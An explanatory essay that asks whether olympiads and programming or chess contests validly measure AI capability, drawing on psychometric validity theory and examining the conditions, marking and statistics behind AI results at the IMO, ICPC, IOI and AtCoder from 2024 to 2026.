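# Are olympiads and chess tournaments valid tests of AI capability?

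## What contests measure in people, and what validity means for an AI test

A competition benchmark is a test of artificial intelligence (AI) taken from a contest for people, such as a mathematics olympiad or a programming championship, or a tournament in which AI systems play one another. Like other benchmarks, it has a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. Researchers used games as benchmarks long before they used olympiads. Chess became a regular part of Cold War competition between the United States and the Soviet Union, as Raji, Bender and colleagues recount in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), and researchers later moved on to Atari games, Go and StarCraft. Most entrants today are large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and answer in text. The companies that build them cite medals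 and tournament places as proof of ability.

It is not obvious which ability an olympiad measures. Organisers designed olympiads to find and encourage gifted teenagers, not to test models trained on most of the internet. Whether a score means the same thing for a machine as for a person is a question about measurement, and psychologists had studied such questions for decades before language models existed.

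### How the contests work

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school students. Countries send teams of up to six, but every contestant works alone. Under the IMO's *General Regulations* (2025), contestants sit two papers on consecutive days, each with three problems and a limit of four and a half hours. They may bring pens, rulers and compasses, but no books, calculators or computers. Each problem is worth 7 points, for a maximum of 42. The problems require proofs, so markers judge the contestant's written argument, whereas a final-answer problem is marked only on the result. Some IMO problems also ask for a number or a formula, but Epoch AI, a research organisation that follows AI progress, noted in its preview of the 2025 contest that a correct answer without a proof earns at most one point.

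Participating countries propose the problems for the International Mathematical Olympiad, and should submit only new ones that no other competition has used. A jury of team leaders then picks six from a confidential shortlist. Normally no more than half the contestants receive medals, with gold, silver and bronze in a ratio of about 1:2:3, or about one gold for every twelve contestants. The score needed for gold therefore depends on how the other contestants do. By Epoch AI's count, full marks on four problems were enough for gold in three of the ten years before 2025, and the other seven years required five.

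In the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), three university students share one computer for five hours and face ten or more problems. The judges run each submitted program on test data that they prepared in advance and that the team never sees. Under the ICPC's *Contest Rules* for one regional round, the team learns only whether the program passed or, if it failed, whether it crashed, ran too long or gave a wrong answer. Teams rank by the number of problems solved, then by total time. Under the ICPC rules for the 2026 World Finals, each solved problem adds the minutes elapsed since the start plus 20 for every earlier rejected attempt, so a team that succeeds at minute 90 on its third try adds 130 minutes to its total. Wrong attempts on a problem that the team never solves add nothing. Wrong guesses therefore affect the ranking only among teams that solved the same number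 of problems.

In a chess tournament, the difficulty comes from the opponent rather than a set of problems. A win counts one point and a draw half a point, and the International Chess Federation, FIDE (2023), uses these results to calculate each player's rating. The difference between two players' ratings predicts their expected scores. For a game to count, each player must have at least two hours for sixty moves if either player is rated 2400 or higher, while the minimum at lower levels is between an hour and an hour and a half. For 2026, FIDE also accepts some approved events that start from 45 minutes plus 30 seconds a move. Newcomers must play at least five games against rated opponents to appear on the rating list, which FIDE updates every month. An established rating therefore reflects a good deal of slow play against many people, while an olympiad medal depends on six problems.

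### Validity belongs to the interpretation

Mathematical reasoning can't be measured directly, as height can with a tape, so a tester sets tasks and infers the ability from the answers. Psychologists call the ability that such a test is meant to measure a construct. AI researchers also use the term, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats any capability of a language model as a construct.

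Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a particular interpretation of a test score. Samuel Messick stressed in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity is "not a property of the test or assessment as such" but of the meaning of the scores. So we cannot say whether the IMO is a valid test until we state what its score is supposed to show. Messick also held that a score depends on the respondents and the setting as well as the tasks, and that testers must keep checking whether its meaning carries over from one population to another. Testers therefore need to check whether contest scores mean the same thing for AI systems, which are a very new population.

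Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, turned this view into a procedure. The tester writes out the claim as an argument, listing each inference that leads from the test answers to the conclusion, and then checks whether the inferences hold. Ambitious claims need more support than modest ones, but people keep making them because they tend to be more useful. Kane adds that a later inference can fail without invalidating the earlier ones. For example, a mathematics score may accurately show who knows algebra and still be a poor way to choose engineers.

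AI researchers came to these ideas fairly late. In 2021 Raji and colleagues applied them to ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of language tasks, which the field had come to treat as measures of general ability. Shared tests had begun in speech recognition and machine translation, where the test was a sample of the actual job. Researchers then extended the format to "visual understanding" and "language understanding", choosing tasks that were at hand without a theory of the ability they wanted to measure. Raji and colleagues concluded that no finite dataset can represent a general capability. They mostly left games aside, and their complaint about careless selection does not apply to the IMO, whose jury selects problems with great care. But the jury aims to challenge gifted students rather than to cover mathematical reasoning evenly.

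A later and larger survey, *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to measure, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, so it offers little direct evidence about a developer's announcement of a medal. Its worked example, GSM8K, is more relevant here. Bean and colleagues judge this set of grade-school word problems generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school mathematics. They are warier of extending the interpretation of the same scores from "math problems" to "logical reasoning".

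### Two ways for a score to mislead

Messick names two faults that threaten any such interpretation, and he thinks every test has some of both.

One threat to validity is construct underrepresentation, where the test covers too little of the ability. An olympiad covers only pre-university mathematics and questions that someone has already posed and solved, and it gives contestants an afternoon's worth of time at most. Much of a mathematician's work falls outside those limits, including choosing a question worth asking. In the programming contest, a program passes if it gives the right output fast enough, whether or not anyone else could read or maintain it. The choice of numbers in the problems can also narrow what a test covers. Bean and colleagues give the example of the AIME, an American mathematics contest marked on final answers. Students sit it without calculators, so the problems use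 numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score therefore does not predict its performance on larger numbers, which language models struggled with at the time of the review.

The other fault is construct-irrelevant variance, in which the score also reflects something that is not part of the ability. This can lower a score, as when a weak reader fails a history test because of the wording. A strict answer format can do the same to an AI system, and 21.1% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review imposed one. Construct-irrelevant variance can also raise a score, as in Messick's example of a sight-reading exercise that happens to use a piece the musician has already practised. The AI equivalent is contamination, in which the text a model learned from contains the test problems or close copies of them.

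People can reasonably disagree about what counts as irrelevant, because it depends on what the test is meant to measure. Epoch AI describes a problem from the 2025 USAMO, the olympiad that helps to select the American IMO team. The problem touched on a specialist topic, Gabriel graphs, that the setters probably expected no student to know. Language models identified the connection, but it did not lead them to a solution. If it had, their success would have been weak evidence of inventiveness, but it would have shown the wide knowledge of the literature that some people want in an assistant.

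### Three readings of a gold medal

When a company announces that its system reached gold-medal standard, a reader can take the news in at least three ways, from the weakest claim to the strongest:

- **The narrow reading.** The system solved these problems under these conditions. To support it one needs the solutions, competent marking, and an account of the time, the tools and the number of attempts.
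- **The skill reading.** The system has the skill the contest tests, and would do about as well on another paper of the same kind. This takes evidence that the problems were unfamiliar to it and that the success repeats.
- **The general reading.** The system has an ability that is useful elsewhere, in research, say, or in engineering. Here the evidence has to come at least partly from outside the contest.

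For a human medallist most people slide from the narrow reading to the general one without noticing, and they are usually not far wrong. At least a third of the winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, were IMO medallists in their youth, according to Epoch AI. (That figure runs backwards from success, and does not show how many medallists go on to do notable mathematics, but chance could hardly produce it.)

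The inference works because of facts about people that the contest does not test. Contestants share roughly the same limits. Nobody can memorise the mathematical literature or work through ten thousand cases by hand in an afternoon, and the IMO's age limit of about twenty caps their years of practice. So a student who solves a hard problem probably did it by having an idea. People who do well on one kind of mental test also tend to do better than average on others, so a high score in one area is fair evidence of competence in related ones.

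Neither fact necessarily holds for a machine. Stockfish, a chess program, plays far better than any human and can do nothing else. General-purpose language models are a harder case, because a single model writes code, proves theorems and plays chess with limited skill, and these abilities may well be linked. Finding out how closely they are linked requires experiments, because the human pattern is no guide.

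Psychometricians, the specialists in mental measurement, have a formal version of this worry. In the simplest model, the score $x_i$ on problem $i$ depends on an underlying ability $\theta$:

$$x_i = \nu_i + \lambda_i\theta + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $\nu_i$ is a baseline for the problem, $\lambda_i$ is how strongly success on it depends on the ability, and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise. A test shows strong measurement invariance between two groups if $\nu_i$ and $\lambda_i$ are the same for both. Suppose only the most inventive students solve a certain problem, so $\lambda_i$ is large for students, but a language model has seen the trick in an obscure article. For the model, $\nu_i$ is high and $\lambda_i$ is close to zero, so we can learn almost nothing about $\theta$ from its full marks. *Position* (2025), a paper against the use of human tests on AI, argues that no one should treat a model's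 score as equivalent to a person's without checking for invariance. It demonstrates this with a personality test, so it establishes that a check is needed but not whether an olympiad would pass.

A second check does not require human data. If several benchmarks all measure mathematical reasoning, models' scores on them should correlate (convergent validity), and they should correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on tests of something else (discriminant validity).

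### The case for contests

Contests have several advantages over other tests of AI. Bean and colleagues advise benchmark builders to write new problems and keep some of them hidden. The IMO does both every year, at no cost to AI developers and without their involvement, and it provides the scores of several hundred strong students on the same problems for comparison. But this comparison is cruder than it looks. People and machines find different problems hard, as Epoch AI pointed out before the 2025 contest, and the gold cut-off depends only on the human scores. If a year's problems happen to suit machines, gold is easier for them to win.

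Google made the case for games in August 2025, when it launched Game Arena, a public platform where AI models play one another. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* argues that ordinary benchmarks cannot show whether a model solves the problems or remembers the answers, and that scores near 100% no longer separate the best models, which is called saturation. Tests in which people vote for the better answer avoid both problems but depend on the voters' tastes. A game has a clear winner and gets harder as the opponents improve, so it should not saturate. Google also published the harness, the software that connects each model to the game and enforces the rules, and planned more than a hundred matches between every pair of models for the final ranking.

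All of this supports the narrow reading well and gives the skill reading reasonable initial support. Google goes further and adopts the general reading, calling games "a robust signal of their general problem-solving intelligence". It supports this only with an analogy between planning and adapting under pressure in a game and the thinking that science and business require. Google also gives a counterexample in its post, conceding that the chess engine Stockfish would beat every leading language model "without a doubt".

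Alexander Wei of OpenAI offered a different argument in July 2025, when he announced that one of the company's experimental models had reached a gold-medal score on that year's IMO problems. Wei ranked mathematics tests by how long the best people take to solve a problem: about 0.1 minutes for GSM8K, 1 minute for the harder MATH benchmark, 10 for the AIME and 100 for the IMO. (IMO contestants get four and a half hours for three problems, or 90 minutes each, so the last figure is about right.) He said that IMO problems demand a new level of sustained creative thinking. He added that olympiad proofs run to several pages and are hard to check, so they don't suit the usual training method, which rewards a model for answers that a computer can mark. He also said that the model achieved its result through general-purpose methods, not techniques built for the contest.

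The ladder is useful for comparing tests, and a system that climbs it has improved at something. But the minutes measure how long a problem takes a person. A system can solve a hundred-minute problem by recall, or by doing more routine algebra than any student would have time for, without a hundred minutes of human-style thought. The point about checking is also limited, because although an olympiad proof may take an expert a long time to mark, competent markers nearly always agree in the end on whether it is correct. They would agree less often about much of the work people hope to give to AI.

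## Official contest results, 2024 to 2026, and the conditions behind them

Between July 2024 and August 2026, AI systems went from a silver-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad to full marks. At the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the programming contest for school students, they went from the middle of the field to a score above the human winner's. The companies ran these systems under very different conditions. Official markers judged some of the results, while others come from companies' tests of their own models. Readers need to know these conditions to interpret a medal, even narrowly.

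### IMO 2024: four problems in up to three days

Google DeepMind combined two systems for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). AlphaProof wrote proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry. People first translated the problems into formal language. The systems then solved one problem within minutes and took up to three days on the others, according to a company statement quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog. They solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points, a silver-medal result one point below the gold cut-off. Two mathematicians, Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, marked the solutions by the IMO's rules.

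Contestants get nine hours for all six problems, and nobody translates the questions into Lean for them, so Google's result was a poor comparison with students. Google disclosed these differences. The marks were unusually reliable, because a computer had already checked each step of the Lean proofs.

### IMO 2025: two equal scores, one of them official

A year later, systems from Google and OpenAI each scored 35 of 42, exactly the gold cut-off, with full marks on the first five problems and none on the sixth. By The Express Tribune's count, 67 of the 630 students reached the cut-off, and five of them had full marks. This time both systems wrote their proofs in ordinary mathematical language, without tools and within the contest's time limit.

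Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reported that only Google had officially entered. OpenAI ran its model on the published problems on its own, so the IMO could not verify the score, as Gizmodo pointed out. According to Alexander Wei's announcement, three former IMO medallists independently marked each of OpenAI's proofs and settled the scores only when they all agreed. Google had given its model a collection of good solutions to earlier mathematics problems and included general hints about IMO problems in its instructions. Neither company's announcement included the exact prompts or the amount of computation.

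The IMO first coordinated officially with AI developers in 2025, according to GDN Online, and two arguments followed, the first about timing. The IMO had asked the companies it was working with to hold their results until 28 July. OpenAI published on Saturday 19 July, soon after the closing ceremony, and Google followed on Monday 21 July. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that Google had waited for the IMO's permission. Noam Brown of OpenAI replied that the company had consulted a member of the IMO board, who asked only that it wait until after the award ceremony. Brown also said that the IMO had invited OpenAI about two months earlier to enter a version of the contest in Lean. OpenAI declined because it was working on reasoning in ordinary language, he said, and nobody had offered it an ordinary-language version.

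The second argument, over certification, matters more here. Hassabis described Google's result as the first official gold-level grading of an AI system. Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, confirmed the 35 points and praised the clarity of the proofs. But the IMO vouched only for the proofs, not for how Google had obtained them. Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition*, citing the AFP news agency, noted that the organisers could not confirm how much computing power either company had used or whether people had helped during the run.

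In the blog post *IMO 2025* (2025), one of that year's graders calls claims of official grading "misrepresentations at best", because consulting a couple of individual markers is very different from sending work through the IMO's own channels. The grader recalls that at a dinner just after the closing ceremony, employees of an unnamed AI company approached graders with laptops and asked them to mark their model's solutions on the spot.

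Those channels are slow and elaborate, and a few markers with a laptop at a dinner cannot reproduce them. vEnhance (2025), who was a coordinator (the IMO's term for a marker) in both years, describes the process in *IMO 2024 and 2025*. The coordinators for a problem first solve it themselves, then write a marking scheme before seeing any scripts, so they have to guess which partial solutions will turn up. After reading the scripts, they meet the leader of each national team, who argues for the students' marks while the coordinators try to keep the standard even across countries. The 2025 scheme for problem 3 was so strict that vEnhance several times asked the head of the marking team to come over and confirm it to a leader.

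The scheme and the meetings matter most for partial credit, though, and hardly at all for a complete and correct proof. The two companies claimed full marks on five problems and none on the sixth. Both also published their proofs, so any competent reader could check them later. But no reader or marker, however thorough, can tell from a finished proof how many others the system wrote and discarded, or whether a person helped to choose among them.

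Terence Tao, a mathematician who won an IMO gold medal as a boy, made a similar point by imagining a human team whose leader bends the rules. The leader might:

- give the students days instead of hours, or rewrite the problems in a handier form;
- allow textbooks, computer algebra and the internet;
- let all six students work together, and steer them away from dead ends;
- submit only the best of their six solutions to each problem;
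- withdraw quietly if they got nowhere.

A team that might miss bronze under the normal rules could then win gold reliably. Several items on this list apply to the AI results. Google's 2024 run had extra days and rewritten problems, and its 2025 run had hints, though only general ones. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* adds that models often write many solutions and select the strongest, which is like letting several students work separately and hand in one paper. Tao declined to comment on any self-reported result whose method the company had not disclosed before the contest.

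Tao's comparison has limits, because nearly all teenagers would still score close to zero with most of these advantages. A 35 therefore remains good evidence of ability, whatever the system was allowed. The conditions matter much more for ranking two AI systems, or for ranking a system against one of the students who tied with it. vEnhance counted a 45-way tie at 35 points.

### IMO 2026: full marks and a stricter procedure

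In July 2026 two Chinese technology companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced that their models had each scored 42 out of 42. Only seven of the 666 contestants in Shanghai achieved that score, according to an AFP report in The Standard.

The IMO now had a clearer procedure for AI entries. Companies received the problems only after the students had sat the exam and had to submit solutions within a set time. Xiaohongshu said the solutions went to the IMO's organisers for grading and the test allowed no human intervention. This addressed two of the complaints from 2025, because the IMO now controlled the timing and companies no longer had to look for markers at a dinner. The ban on human help is harder to enforce. None of the published accounts describes anyone from the IMO watching the systems run, so readers still have to trust the companies on this.

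Nvidia, the chip maker, also entered officially. Its system scored 30 points, one above the gold cut-off, and its engineers have published far more about their run than anyone else has about theirs. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge et al., 2026) describes a search with several stages. For each problem, three versions of the company's Nemotron 3 Ultra model wrote a total of 384 attempted proofs. Two of the versions then judged every proof eight times each, and the system accepted a proof only if it received full marks all 16 times. If none passed, the system revised the most promising ones and tried again, for up to eight rounds. Finally, the three versions scored the surviving proofs on the IMO's seven-point scale, and the system submitted the best one for each problem.

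The run produced 2.31 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. It took about 4,800 GPU-hours, equivalent to running more than 500 high-end AI chips for the length of both exam sessions. The system used no internet access, formal prover or other outside tool, and it finished each of the six submitted proofs within 100 minutes of the start of that problem's session. Nvidia released the prompts, the code, the specially trained models and the submitted proofs, so outsiders can see how the system earned its 30 points.

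Its results also show why outside marking is useful. The official graders gave full marks on four problems and one point each on problems 3 and 6. Nvidia's own model judges had put the total at about 32 because they gave too much credit to the two failed proofs. Moshkov and colleagues later tried a second panel of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which made the same mistake. Two points is a small error, but it would have led the developers of a system that deserved 28 to announce a gold medal.

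The medal is less informative than the score because the cutoff for gold changes from year to year. Google's 28 points earned silver in 2024, and Nvidia's 30 earned gold in 2026. The same 30 points would have been five short of gold in 2025.

Other perfect scores in 2026 were unofficial. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the problems to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, the start-up Axiom Math and China's Moonshot AI, and said all four scored 42. AFP did not report who marked the proofs.

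### Four solutions to every problem

An official entry contains one solution per problem, so it cannot show whether the system would do as well on a second try. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published with Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, describes the company's own unofficial test of the model, which did repeat the attempt.

Anthropic asked the model for a rigorous, self-contained proof of each of the six 2026 problems. It allowed no tools or surrounding software and limited each answer to 256,000 tokens. The model wrote four independent solutions to each problem. Another model drafted a marking scheme for each problem, and Anthropic checked the schemes against publicly available solutions. Three models then judged each proof separately, and a proof passed only if all three judged it correct. All 24 passed. Human experts also marked one solution per problem, which Anthropic had chosen beforehand,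 and gave each one 7 out of 7.

Choosing the solutions in advance was sensible because it prevented anyone from sending the experts only the best-looking proofs. Anthropic gives the model's knowledge cut-off as May 2026, and the contest took place later, on 15 and 16 July, so the model is less likely to have seen the problems in training.

The marking of the other 18 solutions is weaker, because only models judged them, and two of the three judges were Anthropic's own. Model judges can also agree with one another and be wrong. In one of Nvidia's development tests, three versions of its model gave a proof full marks in all 24 of their judgments, although a counterexample refutes the proof's conclusion. Anthropic's judges had marking schemes and Nvidia's did not, so Anthropic's were probably more reliable, and the six human marks agree with theirs. One of the 24 solutions also needed a second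 try at a lower effort setting, because the model had used up its token limit, so on a strict count at least one attempt failed.

Suppose that all the marks are right. The 24 solutions then amount to four complete papers with full marks. If the model gets full marks on this paper with probability $q$, the chance of four perfect papers in a row is $q^4$. That chance falls to 5% when

$$q = 0.05^{1/4} \approx 0.47$$

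A model that produced a perfect paper only half the time would still pass this test about once in sixteen tries. The result is unlikely to be due to a single lucky run, but it does not show that the model would get full marks nearly every time.

The test also shows that a score is a poor measure of how many tokens an entry used. The 24 accepted solutions used at most 256,000 tokens each, or about 6 million in total. Nvidia's official entry used nearly 400 times that maximum and scored 12 points fewer.

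### Programming contests, 2024 to 2026

Marking is much less of a problem in programming, where every entry faces the same hidden tests. The open questions are about resources and who supervised the run.

At the 2025 World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems and Google's solved 10. The best human team solved 11, as The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025) reported. Google's ten included problem C, which no human team solved. The AI systems competed separately from the students but followed ICPC rules under the organisers' supervision, according to VentureBeat (2025). OpenAI said it received the same problem file and the same five hours as the students, and sent its programs to an official ICPC judge.

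OpenAI entered GPT-5, which was already on sale, together with an unreleased experimental model. Both wrote candidate programs, and the experimental model chose which ones to submit. GPT-5 wrote the correct programs for 11 problems, and the experimental model solved the last and hardest one on the ninth submission. The eight rejected attempts would have added 160 penalty minutes to a human team's total, but the team would still have finished first. One of OpenAI's researchers told Willison (2025) that the models could compile and test their programs but had no internet access. Google's system also ran its code before submitting it, according to SQ Magazine (2025). Letting the models run code seems fair, since the student teams have a computer too.

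In 2026 OpenAI competed at the AtCoder World Tour Finals, a Japanese contest for the world's strongest competitive programmers, in an exhibition match rather than as an ordinary entrant. Its system solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points, while the best human scored 4,300, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). No human solved problem C or problem E. Two problems gave the system trouble. It made several unsuccessful attempts at both in the first two hours, then solved one after about three hours and the other later. Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said that the system was a model with a small harness for increasing test-time compute, the computation a model uses while answering, and that it had no internet access. OpenAI also sponsored the event, though a sponsor cannot easily influence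 an automatic judge.

At the informatics olympiad, OpenAI's system narrowly missed a bronze medal in 2024. In 2025 it ranked behind only five of the 330 human contestants. The olympiad has six problems worth 100 points each. Each problem is divided into subtasks, so a slow or partly correct program can earn partial credit. Contestants may submit up to 50 programs per problem.

Nearly 400 students took part in the 2026 IOI in Tashkent. People's Daily Online's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026) reported that the winner, Xu Qiwen, scored 498.27 points. Nvidia ran a system on the same problems during the contest, before they became public, and it scored 535.4. The gold cut-off was 361.12. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) say they believe this was the first time an AI system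 had outscored the top human on an IOI problem set. They also state that the run was unofficial and that the IOI did not supervise it.

Nvidia kept to the contest's two five-hour sessions, its ban on internet access and its limit of 50 submissions per problem, but used up to 760 AI chips at once. The system worked in five rounds. In each of the first four, it wrote up to 200 programs per problem, submitted ten, and used the subtask scores to guide the next round. In the last round, it wrote up to 1,000 programs and again submitted ten. It could therefore write up to 1,800 programs per problem within the submission limit. A student could not do anything similar in five hours, and Ficek and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison does not involve equal resources.

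They also repeated the experiment after the contest, which developers rarely do, running a more general version of the system five times on the same problems. The scores ranged from 495.0 to 545.8, with an average of 521.7. Every run was far above the gold cut-off, but the lowest would have finished just behind Xu. These results strongly support the claim that the system performs at gold level on these problems. It would likely beat the best human on most runs, but not all.

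### The conditions side by side

| Contest and entrant | Score | Who set the conditions | Who marked | Time, tools and submissions | Missing from the accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO 2024, Google DeepMind | 28 of 42 | Google DeepMind | Two outside mathematicians | Up to three days a problem; problems translated by hand; formal proof software | Compute, failed runs |
| IMO 2025, Google | 35 of 42 | Google, in coordination with the IMO | IMO coordinators | Contest time; no tools; general hints and past solutions | Compute, exact prompts, discarded attempts |
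| IMO 2025, OpenAI | 35 of 42 | OpenAI | Three former medallists | Contest time; no tools or internet | Compute, exact prompts, discarded attempts |
| IMO 2026, Huawei and Xiaohongshu | 42 of 42 each | IMO | IMO | Set time limit; no human help | Compute, prompts, tools, discarded attempts |
| IMO 2026, Nvidia | 30 of 42 | IMO | IMO | Contest time; no tools; one proof per problem, chosen from hundreds | Very little |
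| IMO 2026, Claude Opus 5 | 42 of 42 | Anthropic | Three models; human experts for 6 of 24 solutions | Token limit instead of a clock; no tools; four solutions per problem | Running time, wording of the prompt, names of the experts |
| ICPC 2025, OpenAI | 12 of 12 | ICPC | ICPC judge | Five hours; could run code; no internet; nine submissions on the last problem | Compute, number of programs written |
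| ICPC 2025, Google | 10 of 12 | ICPC | ICPC judge | Five hours; could run code | Compute, number of programs written |
| AtCoder 2026, OpenAI | 8,300 points, 5 of 5 | AtCoder exhibition, sponsored by OpenAI | Contest judge | No internet; repeated attempts on two problems | Compute, prompts, number of programs written |
| IOI 2026, Nvidia | 535.4 of 600 | Nvidia, following IOI rules | Contest's submission platform | Two five-hour sessions; could run code; no internet; up to 50 submissions per problem | Full training data |

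### How far an official result goes

An official result is good evidence for the narrow reading. Under the 2026 procedure, the IMO's involvement establishes that the submitted proofs earned their marks and that the company met a deadline. For most purposes, that is enough to conclude that the system solved the problems. The result does not show how much computation or selection the system needed, which readers have so far learned only when a company chose to publish it.

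Official marking also leaves failures hidden, because AI companies announce their own scores and can withhold bad ones. The IMO, by contrast, publishes every student's marks on each problem. Its 2026 results show that an American silver medallist scored zero on problem 2 and full marks on three other problems (IMO, 2026). Suppose ten companies enter, each with a one-in-five chance of gold. On average, two will win gold, and if only the winners announce their results, the public will hear nothing about the other eight. Both announcements would be true, but readers would overestimate how reliable such systems are. *IMO 2025*, written by a grader, calls for an arbiter outside the companies to set and publish the conditions. The 2026 procedure partly does this, but a public list of all entrants and their scores would help at least as much.

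The same grader warned that the exam changes so much from year to year that a precise comparison of one year's models with the next is almost impossible, so the rise from 28 to 35 to 42 points needs careful interpretation. In 2025 the first five problems were unusually accessible, which probably helped the AI systems as well as the students. But an easier paper can't explain the rise from 35 to 42 points in 2026, because the gold cut-off fell from 35 to 29 that year, which means the students found the paper harder, and several systems still got full marks.

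None of these results provides enough evidence to treat a contest score as a measure of skill. Anthropic's four solutions per problem and Nvidia's five extra runs show how consistently a system performs on problems it has already faced, but not how it would do on six new ones.

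## What experts find when they read the problems and the solutions

Full marks on a proof show that it is correct, but someone has to read the problem and the solution to learn how hard the problem was and what solving it took. Mathematicians and competitive programmers have done this for several contests. Their findings matter most for the skill reading of a medal, the claim that a system that solved these problems would also solve others of the same kind.

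### A lopsided exam

Evan Chen, who coaches the American IMO team, rates olympiad problems on a difficulty scale called MOHS, where 5 is an easy IMO problem, 25 is medium, 40 is hard and 50 is "brutal". The ratings are one person's judgement, but people in the olympiad world take them seriously. An IMO paper usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. Chen rated the first five problems of the 2025 paper 5, 20, 25, 15 and 15, and the sixth 50. Only one other paper since 2000 had five problems at 25 or below, and only two other problems in that time reached 50.

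Google's and OpenAI's systems both solved the first five problems of the 2025 IMO and failed the sixth. Greg Burnham argued in Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) that this was bad luck for anyone hoping to learn about new abilities. Google had already announced in May 2025 that its Deep Think system had solved a problem from that year's USAMO rated 30 for difficulty. AlphaProof, the company's formal system, had solved a problem rated 40 at the 2024 IMO. Since the 2025 IMO had no problems rated between 25 and 50, the new systems had no realistic chance to beat either result.

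Models already on sale were not far behind. MathArena, a university project that tests models on new mathematics contests, gave them the same paper. In four tries, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the problem rated 25 and earned substantial partial credit on the two rated 15. This was not quite ordinary use, because for each try the model wrote 32 solutions and picked one by judging them in a knockout. Burnham concluded that the gold medals were an incremental step.

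The argument relies on a scale that measures difficulty for people, and Burnham's own account includes a problem where that scale was a poor guide to difficulty for AI. Problem 1, rated 5, was the easiest on the paper for the students, yet none of the public models that MathArena tested solved it. On that problem, the experimental systems did outperform the models available to the public at the time. Burnham calls it possibly the most interesting of the six problems and guesses that the new systems just needed more time to think.

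### An easy problem solved the long way

In Problem 1, exactly $n$ different straight lines must cover every dot in a triangle of dots with $n$ dots along each side. A line is "sunny" if it is not parallel to any side of the triangle. The task is to find how many of the lines can be sunny. For every $n$ from 3 upwards, the answer is 0, 1 or 3.

A person can reach the answer by counting the dots on the edge of the triangle. There are $3(n-1)$ of them, and a line that doesn't run along a side touches at most two, so $n$ such lines cover at most $2n$. When $n$ is 4 or more, that is too few to cover the edge, so at least one line must run along a side. Removing that line and its dots leaves a triangle of the same shape, one size smaller, with one fewer line and the same number of sunny lines. Repeating this step reduces the problem to $n=3$, which a person can check by hand.

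Chen's reference solution covers the shrinking step in one sentence, while Google's and OpenAI's proofs both take paragraphs of algebra. Burnham guesses that the models cannot "see" that taking away a side leaves a similar triangle, so they have to establish it with symbols. Burnham had noticed the same weakness in other models.

On problem 3, rated 25, the AI solutions looked much more human. The problem asks how fast a function on the positive integers can grow if it satisfies a certain divisibility condition. Chen plugs in prime numbers, deduces that every value of the function is a power of 2 (apart from one trivial case), and then bounds the size of those powers. The models used the same approach with small variations. According to Burnham, this is because the problem can be solved by repeatedly taking the obvious next step. OpenAI's proof also uses ordinary logic, but the model wrote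 it in terse notes. One reader quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* compared the two companies' proofs of the same problem and found OpenAI's impenetrable.

Problem 6 is to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can cover a 2025-by-2025 grid so that exactly one square in each row and each column is left uncovered. The minimum is 2112, although the natural first guess is 4048. Proving that no smaller number works is harder than finding 2112. No language model found the number. An OpenAI researcher said that the company's model at least recognised that it had not solved the problem, which Burnham considers plausible.

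So the same seven points can reflect different strengths. Problem 1 mostly tests whether a student notices something about a picture, but it tested whether these systems could carry out a long symbolic argument without a mistake. The student's success suggests they would do well on another problem that depends on a picture, while the system's success suggests it would do well on any problem that can be solved with algebra, which may still be a very wide range. Mathematicians who marked AI attempts at research questions saw a similar tendency, and Scientific American describes a model that carried through a strategy which the people who set the problem had identified but thought too tedious to pursue.

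Burnham does think the gold medals show reliability. Each company submitted one solution per problem, and the solutions to the five solved problems had no logical gaps. Computers can't check a proof in ordinary language the way they check one in Lean, so the systems had to write proofs that held up when people read them. Even a system that discarded many drafts had to recognise a sound proof without an answer key. That is a useful ability, though five problems are a small sample for judging it.

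### How little six problems can tell

Suppose a system has the same chance $p$ of solving each problem, and that success on one problem has no bearing on the others. The probability that it solves at least five of six is

$$P(\text{at least 5}) = 6p^5(1-p) + p^6$$

The first term covers the six ways to miss exactly one problem, and the second covers a perfect paper. The sum is $0.30 + 0.12 = 0.42$ for a system with $p = 0.70$ and $0.40 + 0.38 = 0.78$ for one with $p = 0.85$. The stronger system fails half as often, which would make a large difference to anyone using it. But if we began with no idea which system we had, five or more solved problems would favour the stronger one by less than two to one (0.78 against 0.42). If we also know that it solved exactly five, as both companies' systems did in 2025, the odds fall to about 1.3 to one.

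More exams would help. Results of five or better in three separate years would favour the stronger system by about six to one, but nobody enters the same model three years in a row.

Both assumptions are doubtful. A system's chances of solving each problem are not equal when a paper has five manageable problems and one very hard one. A system with a 99% chance on each of the first five would solve at least five problems in 95% or more of its attempts, whether its chance on the sixth was zero or one in three. Results on the 2025 paper therefore could not distinguish a system that could not solve any of the hardest problems from one that solved a third of them.

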